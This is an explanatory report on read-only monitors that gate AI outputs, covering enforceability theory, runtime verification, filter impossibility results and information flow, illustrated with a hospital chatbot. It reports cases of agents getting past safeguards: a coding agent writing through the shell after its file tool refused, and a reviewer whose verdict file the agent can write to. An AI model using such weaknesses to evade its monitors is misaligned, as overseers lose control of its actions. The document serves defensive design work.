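# Read-only monitors that gate the outputs of generative AI

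## What a read-only output monitor is

A read-only output monitor is a program that inspects a generative AI system's output and decides whether to release it, but cannot change it. Organisations place such monitors between a language model and the people who read its answers, or between an AI agent and the files and accounts it acts on. The idea is older than language models, as security engineers have tried since the early 1970s to put small checking programs in front of large programs that nobody could vouch for.

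Suppose a patient who went home yesterday after an operation asks the hospital's chatbot how often to take the paracetamol that the ward prescribed. A language model drafts four sentences: how much to take, how many hours to leave between doses, a warning that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, and when to ring the ward. The hospital's software holds the draft and sends a copy to a second program, which compares it with the medication record and a list of prohibited content, then returns one word, "release" or "withhold". If the word is "release", the software sends the draft to the patient's phone; otherwise, it sends a standard notice with the ward's telephone number.

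The language model is the *generator*, the second program is the *monitor*, and the rules the monitor applies are its *policy*. The *gate* is the mechanism that holds the draft and acts on the monitor's verdict. The *release boundary* is the point after which the hospital can no longer take the text back, which in this case is when the text is sent to the phone. For an AI agent, the output is a proposed action, such as a tool call or a file change, and the release boundary is the point at which the action takes effect.

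*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) describes a policy of this kind for medication instructions generated after a consultation. Automated checks flag text that contradicts the structured record of dosage, timing and route, omits warnings about known contraindications, or is too hard for a patient with a cognitive impairment to read. Flagged text goes to a human reviewer, who can approve it, reject it or ask for a revision.

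### Either the text or nothing

A monitor is read-only and non-authoritative if the system releases either the candidate output *y*, byte for byte, or nothing. *Read-only* means that the monitor can inspect *y* but cannot edit it, replace it or add to it. *Non-authoritative* means that the monitor's verdict can affect whether *y* is released but cannot change the content of *y*.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) describes this kind of monitor as a function *F*(*u*, *w*) that takes a prompt *u* and an output *w*, and returns 1 to block the output or 0 to pass it. Because the function returns only one bit, the monitor can't add any text of its own.

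"Byte for byte" is meant to rule out even harmless edits, such as stripping a link or tidying the spacing. "Nothing" still allows the patient to see a notice, provided the hospital wrote it in advance and it is the same for every withheld answer, because such a notice carries no content from the monitor. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes designs for models that screen users' queries. One design replaces the answer with a fixed refusal, and another adds the screening model's own explanation to the refusal. If the design with the explanation were used to screen outputs, it would fail the definition even though it never changes *y*, because the user would see text the monitor wrote.

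People use "non-authoritative" in two ways. In the first, the monitor only advises. It attaches a verdict, and a nurse or another program decides what to do. In the second, the gate must follow the verdict, and the monitor lacks authority only over the wording. This report counts both as read-only monitors, but the difference matters in practice because a binding monitor can silence the chatbot altogether.

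### Neighbouring designs

Several other components sit in the same place and are often also called "guardrails". The table distinguishes them by what they can do to an output.

| Component | Reads content | Changes content | Can withhold | Sends its verdict back to the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive logger | Yes | No | No | No, it returns no verdict |
| Advisory monitor | Yes | No | No, another party decides | Sometimes |
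| Binding gate | Yes | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Redactor | Yes | Yes, by deleting or masking | Parts of the text | Rarely |
| Rewriter | Yes | Yes, without limit | Often | Sometimes |
| Constrained decoding | Yes, as the text forms | Yes, by limiting each next word | No finished text to withhold | Continuously, since it works inside generation |

A logger neither changes outputs nor blocks them. *Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a control layer for AI agents, argues that the inability to block is architectural because a record made after the fact, however good, cannot refuse an action or stop one when part of the system fails. With only a log, the hospital would learn about a wrong dose after the patient had read it.

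Real products combine functions from different rows. *guardscope* (2026) lists Llama Guard, a model that classifies text, next to Presidio, a tool that detects and redacts sensitive content. An output check in *NeMo Guardrails*, a toolkit for putting checks around a language model, can reject an answer or alter it, for example by removing sensitive data. The output guard in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) blocks responses with prohibited content, revises those with faults it can repair, and approves the rest unchanged. Whether a system has a read-only monitor therefore depends as much on its configuration as on which product it uses.

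Constrained decoding differs from the other methods because it helps shape the text instead of judging it. A language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a constrained decoder removes from each choice the tokens that would break a formal rule, such as a grammar for valid database queries. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) credits such methods with substantial progress in forcing model outputs into formal representations, but treats the general translation of open-ended language into formal terms as unsolved.

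A monitor that doesn't edit outputs can still influence their wording. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the check returns pass, block or revise, with a reason, to the component that coordinates the work, and that verdict drives a revision loop. Each draft still goes out unchanged or not at all, but earlier verdicts helped to select the draft that finally passes. Huang and colleagues go further and put the monitor's advice into the generator's input. Their guardian labels the user's query, explains the label in a sentence or two, and places both in front of the query before the model answers.

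### Why give up editing

If a monitor that can edit is wrong, or an attacker has taken it over, it could change "every six hours" to "every two hours", and the patient would read a dangerous instruction that appeared to come from the chatbot. A monitor that can only redact could do similar damage by deleting "not" from "do not take this with alcohol". A read-only monitor cannot change the text, so its only possible errors are withholding an acceptable answer (a *false alarm*) and releasing a prohibited one (a *miss*).

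A read-only monitor also makes it easier to trace faults in the text. If a patient complains, the hospital knows that the generator wrote every word and the monitor only gave a verdict. If the monitor could rewrite the text, someone would have to compare the draft with the final version to find out which program introduced the fault. The monitor would also be another generator, so its sentences would need checking for the same reasons as the first generator's.

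An inspector can check that a monitor is read-only by comparing the text before and after the gate and looking for any difference. No comparison this simple can show whether a rewriter made a good change.

A read-only gate can block a useful answer because of one bad sentence. Suppose the chatbot's draft gets the interval between doses wrong and everything else right. A redactor could drop the faulty sentence and a rewriter could correct it. The read-only gate has to withhold all four sentences, including the warning about cold remedies and the advice on when to ring. Amer and colleagues argue that information withheld by any guardrail may be what someone needed to recognise a danger or find a remedy, so blocking more does not automatically make anyone safer. A guard that blocks everything lets no prohibited output through, but it also gives the patient no information.

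How often a gate refuses harmless material depends on the monitor. Huang and colleagues tested several screening models on queries labelled harmless or harmful. Llama Guard 3 classified 96% of the harmful queries correctly but only 57% of the harmless ones, so a strict gate that followed it would have refused about four in ten harmless queries. WildGuard, another screening model, classified 89% of the harmful queries and 92% of the harmless ones correctly. The test used queries rather than answers, and a test collection differs from a hospital's ordinary traffic. Still, the gap of 35 percentage points on harmless queries between two models built for the same job suggests that many mistaken refusals come from the choice of monitor rather than from gating itself.

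Some of the difficulty does lie in gating. *Kairos* (2026), a security design for AI agents, argues this for actions. Whether an action is legitimate often depends on where a piece of data came from and what the user intended. The monitor can only approximate the data's origin, and nobody can specify intent fully in advance, so a monitor that must answer yes or no immediately will err towards refusing legitimate work or towards releasing attacks. *Kairos* holds effects in a staging area and decides later, when there is more evidence. A hospital can do something similar by sending doubtful answers to a nurse, if a nurse is available and the patient can wait.

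A faulty read-only monitor is less dangerous than a faulty editor, but it could still mislead patients without changing any text, for example by withholding every warning and releasing every reassurance.

### Anderson's reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to be able to use the same computer at the same time. The obstacle was that a malicious user with a legitimate account could write a program to seize control of the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on the problem and set out the concept of a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the user behind it may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and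 permitted operations such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker could alter it. It must always be invoked, and any program exempted from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being small enough to prove correct.

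A Honeywell computer of the time did not meet the requirements for a reference monitor. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a reference monitor of sorts. But most of the operating system, GCOS III, ran with that confinement switched off, even when working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself could be considered the checking mechanism, but it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

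**Always invoked.** Every output must pass through the monitor, a requirement security engineers now call *complete mediation*. For the hospital, monitoring the chat window is not enough, because the same answer might also reach the patient in an emailed transcript or through a read-aloud feature that a developer later connected straight to the generator. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) reports the equivalent in coding agents. The file tool in Google's Gemini CLI refuses to write outside the project folder, but in all five runs with a real model, the model wrote a file there through the command shell. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had refused.

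**Tamper-proof.** The generator must be unable to alter the monitor's program, policy, verdicts or records. ARM, the monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026), runs in a separate process from the language model and links its log entries cryptographically, so that later changes leave a trace. A monitor that is itself a language model is harder to protect, because the generator may include an argument for release in the text under review. Li and colleagues examined the model-based reviewer in OpenAI's Codex CLI and found that it receives the agent's own justification along with the proposed action, and that Codex CLI stores the verdict in a file the agent can write to. They did not try to exploit this exposure by crafting text that would win approval for a harmful action.

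Anderson requires a monitor to be **small enough to verify**. A rule that extracts a dose from the chatbot's answer and compares it with the record might take a few dozen lines, and a careful reader could check them all. A language model that judges whether an answer is medically sound has billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can verify it in Anderson's sense. ARM avoids this problem by using four layers of deterministic rules, any of which can deny an action. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which uses Anderson's requirements as a checklist for agent defences, notes that letting a language model write the policy already makes this requirement harder to meet.

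The hospital can verify part of the system by separating the gate from the monitor that issues verdicts. The gate releases *y* if and only if it holds a "release" verdict for that exact *y*, and an engineer can verify that it follows this rule. Whether the verdicts are any good is a separate question, which the hospital can answer for a model-based monitor only by measurement.

A rule in the generator's own instructions, such as "never state a dose that is not in the record", is no substitute for an output monitor. Li and colleagues conclude that rules in a prompt meet none of the three requirements. The rule is inside the generator it is meant to restrain. The model processes it as text along with the patient's question and any documents it has read, and cannot reliably tell these apart.

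Anderson's concept does not fully carry over to the chatbot. His monitor looked up permissions in a table, but the hospital's monitor has to judge what a paragraph means, which it can't look up. The 1972 study's concept also excluded several things, including the correct identification of users. If the chatbot opens the wrong patient's record, the dose in its answer may still match that record, and even a flawless monitor will release it.

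In the study, Anderson was sceptical of testing a system's security with "tiger teams", groups hired to break into it. A team that succeeds has found a flaw, but a failed attempt establishes very little about the system's security, because the result depends on how good the team was.

### Rules over time, and labels on data

Many policies concern more than one output. *Runtime verification* is the branch of computer science that checks a running system against a formal rule about its *trace*, the sequence of events so far. Engineers write the rule, often derive the monitor from it automatically, and set up the system to report each relevant event. For example, the hospital might require the chatbot to look up the patient's record before it gives any dose. A monitor for that rule needs two states, "record not yet opened" and "record opened", and raises an alarm if a dose appears in the first.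 The monitor examines only the current conversation and needs no model of how the generator works, so it can be used even when nobody knows how to model the generator. Security automata are the formal version of monitors that can stop a run in this way.

*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and tracks them as programs combine the data. A confidentiality label records who may learn something, and an integrity label records how far to trust it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* states the integrity rule for agents: when a model reads untrusted data, its integrity level drops, and it may no longer authorise actions that require high integrity. So if the chatbot has read a web page that the patient pasted in, it may explain the page but may not change a prescription. The gate can enforce this from the labels alone, without judging whether the page was malicious. Noninterference,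 the strictest property in this field, requires that a change in one component make no difference to what another can observe.

### What has to work, and what happens when it does not

The *trusted computing base* is the set of parts that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. The term goes back to the computer scientist John Rushby, and "trusted" means only that people depend on these parts, whether or not the parts deserve trust. Which parts are included depends on the guarantee. If the hospital promises that no answer that breaks the dosage rules will reach a patient, then the gate, the monitor, the policy, the medication record and the underlying operating system must all work correctly. The generator doesn't have to, because the arrangement is designed to keep that promise however badly the generator behaves.

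A different promise is that the patient reads exactly what the generator wrote. Keeping it depends on the gate and the delivery path but not on the monitor, which couldn't alter the text even if it were buggy or hostile. Designers gain this protection by giving up the monitor's ability to edit.

It holds only if the monitor has no other way to act, and a configuration setting does not establish that. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, audited a mode of OpenAI's Codex in which a model-based reviewer with read-only file permissions approves or refuses requests. Of 599 outcomes they had defined in advance, the reviewer could bring about 134 on its own. Ordinary attempts to write or force-delete files failed, as expected under that setting, but the reviewer could change the variables of a shell session already open to it and roll back an uncommitted database transaction. Chen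 and colleagues distinguish read-only access to files from read-only authority, and the definition above requires read-only authority, at least over the text.

The hospital's monitor may also crash or take too long, which leaves the gate with an answer but no verdict. A gate that then withholds the answer *fails closed*, and one that releases it *fails open*. Security engineers have generally preferred gates that fail closed since the 1970s. Li and colleagues tested whether two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, fail closed by feeding each agent's monitor five kinds of broken reply, including malformed text, a dropped connection and silence. The agent's action stayed blocked in all ten combinations of agent and reply, though only after one to three minutes of retries.

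A patient may not wait three minutes, and failing closed means that any fault in the monitor also stops the chatbot. The hospital might reasonably accept an unchecked answer about visiting hours, but it should not accept one about doses. Withholding those answers is tolerable because the patient still gets the standard notice with the ward's number. Failing open and failing closed both cover only failures that the gate can detect. If a monitor loses its policy file and returns "release" for everything, the gate detects no fault.

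## Theory: which rules a gate can enforce without editing

Even a gate that works perfectly cannot enforce every rule someone might write for it. Computer scientists have worked out the limits fairly exactly, starting with monitors that can only stop a program.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asks which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps one at a time and halts the program when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls, operating-system kernels and Anderson's reference monitor all work this way. The program's steps form a trace, and a step can be anything the monitor sees, such as a memory access, a tool call or a sentence. Schneider first defines a policy very broadly, as any condition on the set of traces a program can produce, and then narrows the definition by considering what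 information the monitor has.

The monitor sees one trace, the one that is happening. It has no access to runs that might have happened instead, so an enforceable policy must be a condition that each trace meets or breaks by itself. (This excludes rules about information flow, which compare one run with others.)

The monitor also has no access to a program's future steps. Suppose a partial trace breaks the rule, but a longer trace that begins the same way would satisfy it. The program might stop at any moment and leave the partial trace as the complete one, so the monitor has to reject it, which also prevents the longer, acceptable trace. So once a trace breaks an enforceable policy, no continuation of that trace can satisfy it.

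The monitor also has to act at a specific step, so it cannot stop a violation that shows only over an infinite run.

Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, rules that some particular bad thing never happens. Formally, *P* is a safety property if every trace σ outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a trace in *P*. Schneider's theorem is that no monitor of this kind can enforce a policy that is not a safety property. Access control is a safety property because the bad thing is a forbidden operation, which later good behavior cannot undo. The rule "nobody waits forever for the printer" is not a safety property, because any finite wait might still end.

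Schneider describes enforceable policies with *security automata*, machines that move between states as they read the trace. His first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Suppose the hospital turns its chatbot into an agent that can read patient records and send messages, and forbids it to send messages after reading a record. The automaton for this rule needs two states.

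| Current state | Agent tries to read a record | Agent tries to send a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record read (start) | Allow, and move to "record read" | Allow | Allow |
| Record read | Allow | Halt the agent | Allow |

In one trace, the agent sends an appointment reminder, looks up the visiting hours, reads a record and calculates when the next dose is due. The automaton stays in its starting state for the first two steps, changes state at the third and allows the fourth, so the gate allows the whole trace. In another, the agent reads a record, looks up a pharmacy's address and tries to send the pharmacy a message. The automaton changes state at the first step and allows the second. It has no transition for the third, so the gate halts the agent before the message is sent.

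The message to the pharmacy may have been proper. The automaton enforced the rule exactly, so any fault is in the rule. Schneider points to a less visible problem. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the automaton's definition of "send" has to cover all of them. If the definition covers only email, for example, an agent could still send a patient's name in the address of a web page it requests.

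Safety properties combine easily. If the hospital runs a privacy monitor and a dosage monitor in sequence, it can enforce both policies without redesigning either monitor. A monitor that enforces a stricter policy than the hospital requires also enforces the required policy, but it blocks some traces that the required policy allows.

Schneider also considered a less drastic response than halting the agent, in which the monitor refuses a step, reports the refusal to the program, and lets it try another. He found that this option does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. The revision loops described earlier, in which a refused draft goes back to the generator with a reason, can therefore recover more useful answers, but they don't let a gate enforce any new type of rule.

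### Monitors that edit

Schneider's monitor can only halt the program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) considers monitors that can also change the program's sequence of actions. It describes a monitor as a machine that reads the sequence a program attempts and outputs the sequence that outside observers see. A *truncation automaton* is Schneider's monitor, which accepts each action or halts the program. A *suppression automaton* can also drop an action and let the program continue. An *insertion automaton* can add actions of its own, and an *edit automaton* can both drop and add actions.

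In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) set two requirements for any such machine. It is *sound* if everything it outputs obeys the policy. It is *transparent* if a sequence that already obeys the policy comes out unchanged or, in a looser version, as an equivalent sequence. For a gate, a miss violates soundness and a false alarm violates transparency. A useful gate has to meet both requirements, because a gate could be sound by withholding everything or transparent by releasing everything.

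Transparency applies only to acceptable outputs. If the chatbot's draft breaks the policy, an edit automaton can meet both requirements by outputting any acceptable text, including text the chatbot never wrote. A read-only monitor is more restricted because it can't edit unacceptable drafts either. It must also satisfy the strict form of transparency, since the looser form would let it rephrase an acceptable answer as long as the meaning stayed the same.

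| Power | Does a read-only gate have it? | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Halt everything from here on | Yes | End the conversation |
| Drop one item and continue | Yes, for whole outputs | Withhold one answer and release the next |
| Drop part of an item | No | Delete one sentence from an answer |
| Add an item | No | Append a missing warning |
| Hold an item and release it later, unchanged | Yes | Keep the answer back until the monitor has read all of it |

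Bauer and colleagues proved that in one important setting, the ability to edit a trace does not let a monitor enforce any more rules. If the program may end at any point, and the monitor may not alter a trace that turns out to be acceptable, even a full edit automaton enforces only safety properties. The proof considers a partial trace that breaks the rule but could become acceptable if the program continued. If the monitor accepts the latest action, the program may stop there, leaving a trace that breaks the rule. If the monitor drops the action, adds another or halts, it has interfered with a trace that might have turned out to be acceptable.

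The 2002 definition requires the monitor to pass on acceptable actions as they arrive. Ligatti and colleagues removed that requirement in 2005, which changed the result. Their edit automaton appears to accept the program's actions but holds them back until the whole sequence is acceptable, much as a database keeps a transaction provisional until it is complete. For example, if the rule is that anyone who takes apples must pay for them, the automaton can hold back the taking until the payment arrives.

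With this technique, an edit automaton can enforce any computable *infinite renewal property* that allows the program to do nothing. A policy is an infinite renewal property if an infinite trace is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. An acceptable trace may break the rule for a while, but it always returns to a point where everything so far is acceptable. Ligatti and colleagues show that this class contains every safety property and many rules that are not safety properties, including rules about transactions.

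The edit automaton in the proof outputs only the program's own actions, in their original order. If the trace is bad, it outputs the longest acceptable beginning. A read-only gate that can hold outputs can do the same. Most of the extra power of edit automata therefore comes from holding outputs back, and a designer can keep that power without editing.

What the designer loses is repair. Bauer and colleagues describe an insertion automaton that releases a resource on behalf of a program that ends without doing so. A read-only gate can't do this, just as it can't add the warning that a chatbot forgot. (Insertion has limits of its own. A monitor without someone's private key, for instance, cannot sign a contract for them.)

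Waiting also has limits. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot hold back an email until it sees whether the program misuses the reply, because there is no reply until the email is sent. Other actions mean something different if they happen later. Holding an action until more is known, as *Kairos* proposes for agents, therefore works only when the agent can do without the action's result in the meantime.

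### "Every stated dose is followed by a warning"

The hospital might well want a rule that requires a warning after every stated dose. The chatbot's answer about paracetamol satisfies this rule because the dose is in its first sentence and the warning about cold remedies is in its third.

Most chatbots stream their text, so the patient reads the first sentence while the model is still writing the third. A gate that has to decide on each sentence as it arrives may therefore see a dose before the model has written the warning that the rule requires. If the gate releases the sentence and the generator then crashes or reaches its length limit, the patient has a dose without a warning. If the gate refuses the sentence, it blocks an answer that would have obeyed the rule two sentences later. No gate that decides sentence by sentence can be both sound and transparent for this rule, and a better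 monitor would not help, because the information it would need doesn't exist yet.

A gate can avoid the problem by buffering the whole answer and giving one verdict on all four sentences. Each step in the trace is then a complete answer, and the rule becomes "no released answer states a dose without a later warning", which is a safety property. Whether a gate can enforce a rule thus depends on how much text it releases at a time.

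Buffering delays the answer. If the model takes ten seconds to write it, a patient using a streaming chatbot can start reading almost at once, but with a buffering gate the patient sees an empty screen for those ten seconds plus the time the monitor takes to read.

The gate can also hold back only part of the text. It releases sentences as they come until one contains a dose, holds that sentence and everything after it until a warning arrives, then releases the held text and resumes streaming. This is the 2005 construction applied to sentences, and it releases text as early as the rule permits. It barely shortens the wait for the paracetamol answer, because the dose is in the first sentence and the patient has to wait for the third. In a long answer with a dose near the end, it would avoid most of the delay. But if the warning never comes, the patient will already have read the beginning,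 so the gate guarantees all or nothing only for each passage, not for the whole answer.

Changing the rule may be easier than changing the gate. "A warning comes before every dose" is a safety property, and a streaming gate can enforce it with two states, much like the rule about messages. The hospital would also have to get the generator to write its answers in that order, or the gate would block many good answers.

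A different rewrite of the rule is enforceable but doesn't guarantee a warning. Suppose the rule is that the sentence after a dose must be a warning, if there is a next sentence. A streaming gate can enforce this by cutting the text off whenever anything else follows a dose, but the patient is then left with a dose and no warning. Schneider's example of a shop has the same weakness. His automaton prevents a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but a seller who takes the payment and then does nothing also complies. He notes that no such automaton can guarantee delivery, because delivery isn't a safety property.

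### Events that a gate can only observe

A rule can be a safety property and still be impossible to enforce. Schneider noticed this with limits on waiting time. A rule such as "nobody waits more than 30 seconds" is broken at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent that by halting the program, because the clock keeps running. He also noted that a monitor can enforce a limit measured in program steps instead of seconds.

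*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this into a general test. It divides the events in a trace into *controllable* ones, which the mechanism can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which the mechanism can see but not prevent. For example, no mechanism can stop a clock tick, and most can't stop an administrator from changing someone's permissions.

Two of their examples, both safety properties in the ordinary sense, show the difference. The first rule forbids logging in for at least three time units after a failure. The mechanism can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can enforce the rule by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. The second rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request. If no delivery happens, the fourth tick after the request breaks the rule, and the mechanism can't enforce it because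 no mechanism can prevent a tick.

Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Every violating trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue and that does not end in an only observable event.
- A program can decide, for any finite trace, whether it is the beginning of an acceptable one.
- The empty trace is acceptable.

Schneider's theorem gave a necessary condition. These conditions are also sufficient, so a designer who has checked them knows that a mechanism exists.

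The hospital's gate controls what the chatbot releases. It can observe but not control the clock, the patient's messages and what the nurses do. The gate can enforce the rule "After a patient reports a rash, the chatbot states no dose until a nurse has looked at the case", because every violation ends with an answer that the gate could have withheld. It cannot enforce "The chatbot answers every question within a minute", because it cannot produce an answer itself. It can only raise an alarm once the minute has passed.

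The test also shows which parts of a system the gate has to control. Every violation of the rule about messages ends with a message, so the gate must be able to stop messages but only needs to see when the agent reads a record. If the agent reads records through a database that the gate can't block, a complete log that reports those reads promptly is enough. To enforce the opposite rule, that the agent reads no record after sending a message, the gate would need control over the database.

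Designers can partly automate this analysis. For rules written as finite-state automata, such as the table above, Basin and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide whether a rule is enforceable and, if so, build the mechanism. In the worst case this takes a lot of computation, and even more for rules with time limits written in temporal logic. For rules that need an unlimited stack of memory, such as "after a failure, undo every step in reverse order", no algorithm can decide enforceability in every case, although particular rules of this type may still be enforceable.

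### Satisfied, violated or inconclusive

A gate has two options, but monitors in runtime verification usually give one of three verdicts. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) describes the standard scheme for rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The verdict is *satisfied* if every possible continuation of the trace obeys the rule, *violated* if every possible continuation breaks it, and *inconclusive* otherwise. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that a definite verdict is permanent, so a gate can act on it immediately. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) shows that the three verdicts are better understood as a more detailed presentation of ordinary LTL than as a separate logic.

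What a gate should do when the monitor's verdict is inconclusive depends on the rule. For "no message is sent after a patient record is read", the verdict is inconclusive until the agent breaks the rule. It is never "satisfied", because an agent that has complied so far might still read a record and then send a message. A gate that released only on "satisfied" would release nothing, so for a safety property the gate has to release on "inconclusive". For "the agent confirms the patient's identity at some point", the verdict is inconclusive until the agent does so, and "satisfied" from then on. It is never "violated", so a gate that released on "inconclusive" would never block anything.

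For some rules, a monitor can never reach a definite verdict from a finite trace. Fischer's example is "every request is eventually followed by an answer", which has the same form as the hospital's rule about doses and warnings. Whatever the chatbot has written so far, it could still add the missing warning, or state another dose and never warn about it. Such rules are common. Fischer cites earlier work in which monitors could never reach a definite verdict on 43 of 97 formulas selected from a collection of typical software specifications.

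A rule can also become impossible to settle partway through a conversation. One example is the rule "either the chatbot begins by confirming the patient's identity, or it follows every dose with a warning". If the conversation begins with the identity check, the monitor returns "satisfied" at once. Otherwise, only the dose requirement remains, and the verdict stays inconclusive permanently. *Runtime Verification* uses the term *ugly prefix* for a beginning from which no continuation leads to a definite verdict. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) gives the classical definition of a *monitorable* rule as one with no ugly prefixes.

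These verdicts assume that a trace can always continue. Buffering works because a chatbot's answer ends. Once a marker shows that the generator has finished, the answer can't continue, so the rule about warnings is either true or false of it. Bauer and colleagues used such a marker in 2002. If every run ends with an explicit stop event, their insertion automaton can wait for that event and then repair the trace, which lets it enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. A read-only gate can't repair the answer, but it can withhold one that it hasn't yet released. Bauer and colleagues also suggest treating a timeout as a stop event, which would deal with a generator that stalls mid-sentence.

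A monitor can also give more definite verdicts if it has a model of the system it watches. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) describes monitors that check only the continuations such a model allows. If the hospital's answers came from a fixed template that always printed a warning after a dose, a monitor with the template could return "satisfied" immediately. A language model can write almost anything next, so a model of the system helps much less with free text.

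Fischer himself proposes giving up certainty. His monitor always returns true or false, with a level of confidence, and he proves that the verdict is eventually correct and that the confidence then grows without limit. The proof assumes that the system moves at random among a finite number of states, and that the monitor has a lower limit on the probability of any possible move. A conversation with a language model may not fit these assumptions. The verdict may also be wrong at first, which makes it a poor basis for releasing a dose that nobody can take back.

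### Rules that are too hard to check

This section has so far assumed that the monitor can easily detect whether a sentence contains a dose or a warning. For many policies, the difficulty is classifying even a single output, and making the gate wait longer doesn't help.

Amer and colleagues define a perfect guard as one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if the generator can produce any finite string, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, which means that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer about whether an output is forbidden. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a rule that a program must never delete a file when run is not, by the same reasoning that shows no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will halt. For an undecidable policy, any guard that blocks every forbidden output also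 blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

A monitor that watches a program run can stop it just before it deletes a file, even though no algorithm can decide from the text of every possible program whether it will delete one. Amer and colleagues show that such a monitor is exact, provided someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop every one of them. This is a good reason to gate an agent's actions and not only the scripts it writes.

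The theorem also doesn't establish how often a guard will be wrong in practice. Amer and colleagues prove that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden while wrongly blocking permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. Because a real language model has a maximum output length, it can produce only finitely many outputs, so a perfect guard for them exists in principle. But that guard might be an impossibly long list that nobody knows how to construct.

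A hospital needs a monitor that finishes while the patient is waiting, so the monitor's computing time is limited. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters with such limits. It proves that for any language model *M*, there is another model *M′* that runs in about the same time, and a measure of harm that counts the outputs of *M′* as harmful, such that no efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the outputs of *M*. A filter is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The result holds even if the filter sees both the prompt and the answer and runs for longer than the model.

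The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take at least a chosen amount of computing time to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. The best-known design relies on the belief that a certain long chain of multiplications has no shortcut. The version published in 2026, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on similar unproven assumptions.

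The theorem about outputs still applies to a larger monitor, because it doesn't assume that the monitor runs faster than the model. The main version of a separate result by Ball and colleagues, about filters on prompts, applies only to filters that run much faster than the model, so a hospital could in principle get around it by spending more on the filter. Ball and colleagues also prove a barrier for filters that may edit prompts within certain limits, which suggests that allowing edits is not an easy way around the problem.

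The theorem is about the worst case, though. Ball and colleagues construct both *M′* and the measure of harm for the proof. Applying that measure can take far more computation than the model or the filter has, and neither can consult it. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in an output. Their example of the hard case is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The harm is in the plan's consequences, and a reader may not find it in the text.

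Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and in the 2026 version they argue that government auditors should have access to a model's internals, such as its weights. Their conclusion goes further than the theorem, which rules out an efficient external filter that works for every possible model and notion of harm. The theorem does not show that a filter will fail for a particular model and rule, or that a filter with access to the weights would succeed.

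The hospital's gate can check in a fraction of a second whether the dose in an answer matches the dose in the record. The rule forbids only a mismatch, so the theorem does not prevent the gate from enforcing it. But holding the answer longer would not let the gate determine whether the chatbot's advice will leave the patient healthier in ten years.

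## Theory: what passes between the generator and the monitor

At the hospital, the monitor receives the chatbot's draft, looks up the medication record and returns a verdict. Each step moves information from one program to another, so keeping the monitor and the generator separate has to mean allowing some flows of information and preventing others. Computer scientists worked out how to state such requirements in the 1970s and early 1980s, mostly for military computers.

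### Labels and flows

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) defines information as flowing from *a* to *b* whenever *a* affects the value of *b*. Every file, variable and user has a label, and a relation between labels determines which flows the system permits. In one example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each label is a set of these categories, and information may flow only to a place whose label includes every category in the information's own label.

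When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the lowest label that both pieces may flow to, which Denning calls the *join*. A medical record combined with a bill gets the label "medical and financial". Labels that fit together in this way form a *lattice*. Much of its structure follows from the need for consistency. If the rules let data flow from a patient's record to a ward summary, and from the summary to a public report, they must also let it flow directly from the record to the report, because someone could get around a ban on the direct flow by going through the summary.

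The monitor's verdict has a label too. Suppose the hospital runs a second chatbot for general enquiries. Its generator has no access to patients' records, but the monitor checks its drafts against them. The verdict depends on the records, so it carries the medical label. If the gate passes the verdict back to the generator, medical information flows to a program with no medical label. The lattice forbids that, even though the verdict is a single word.

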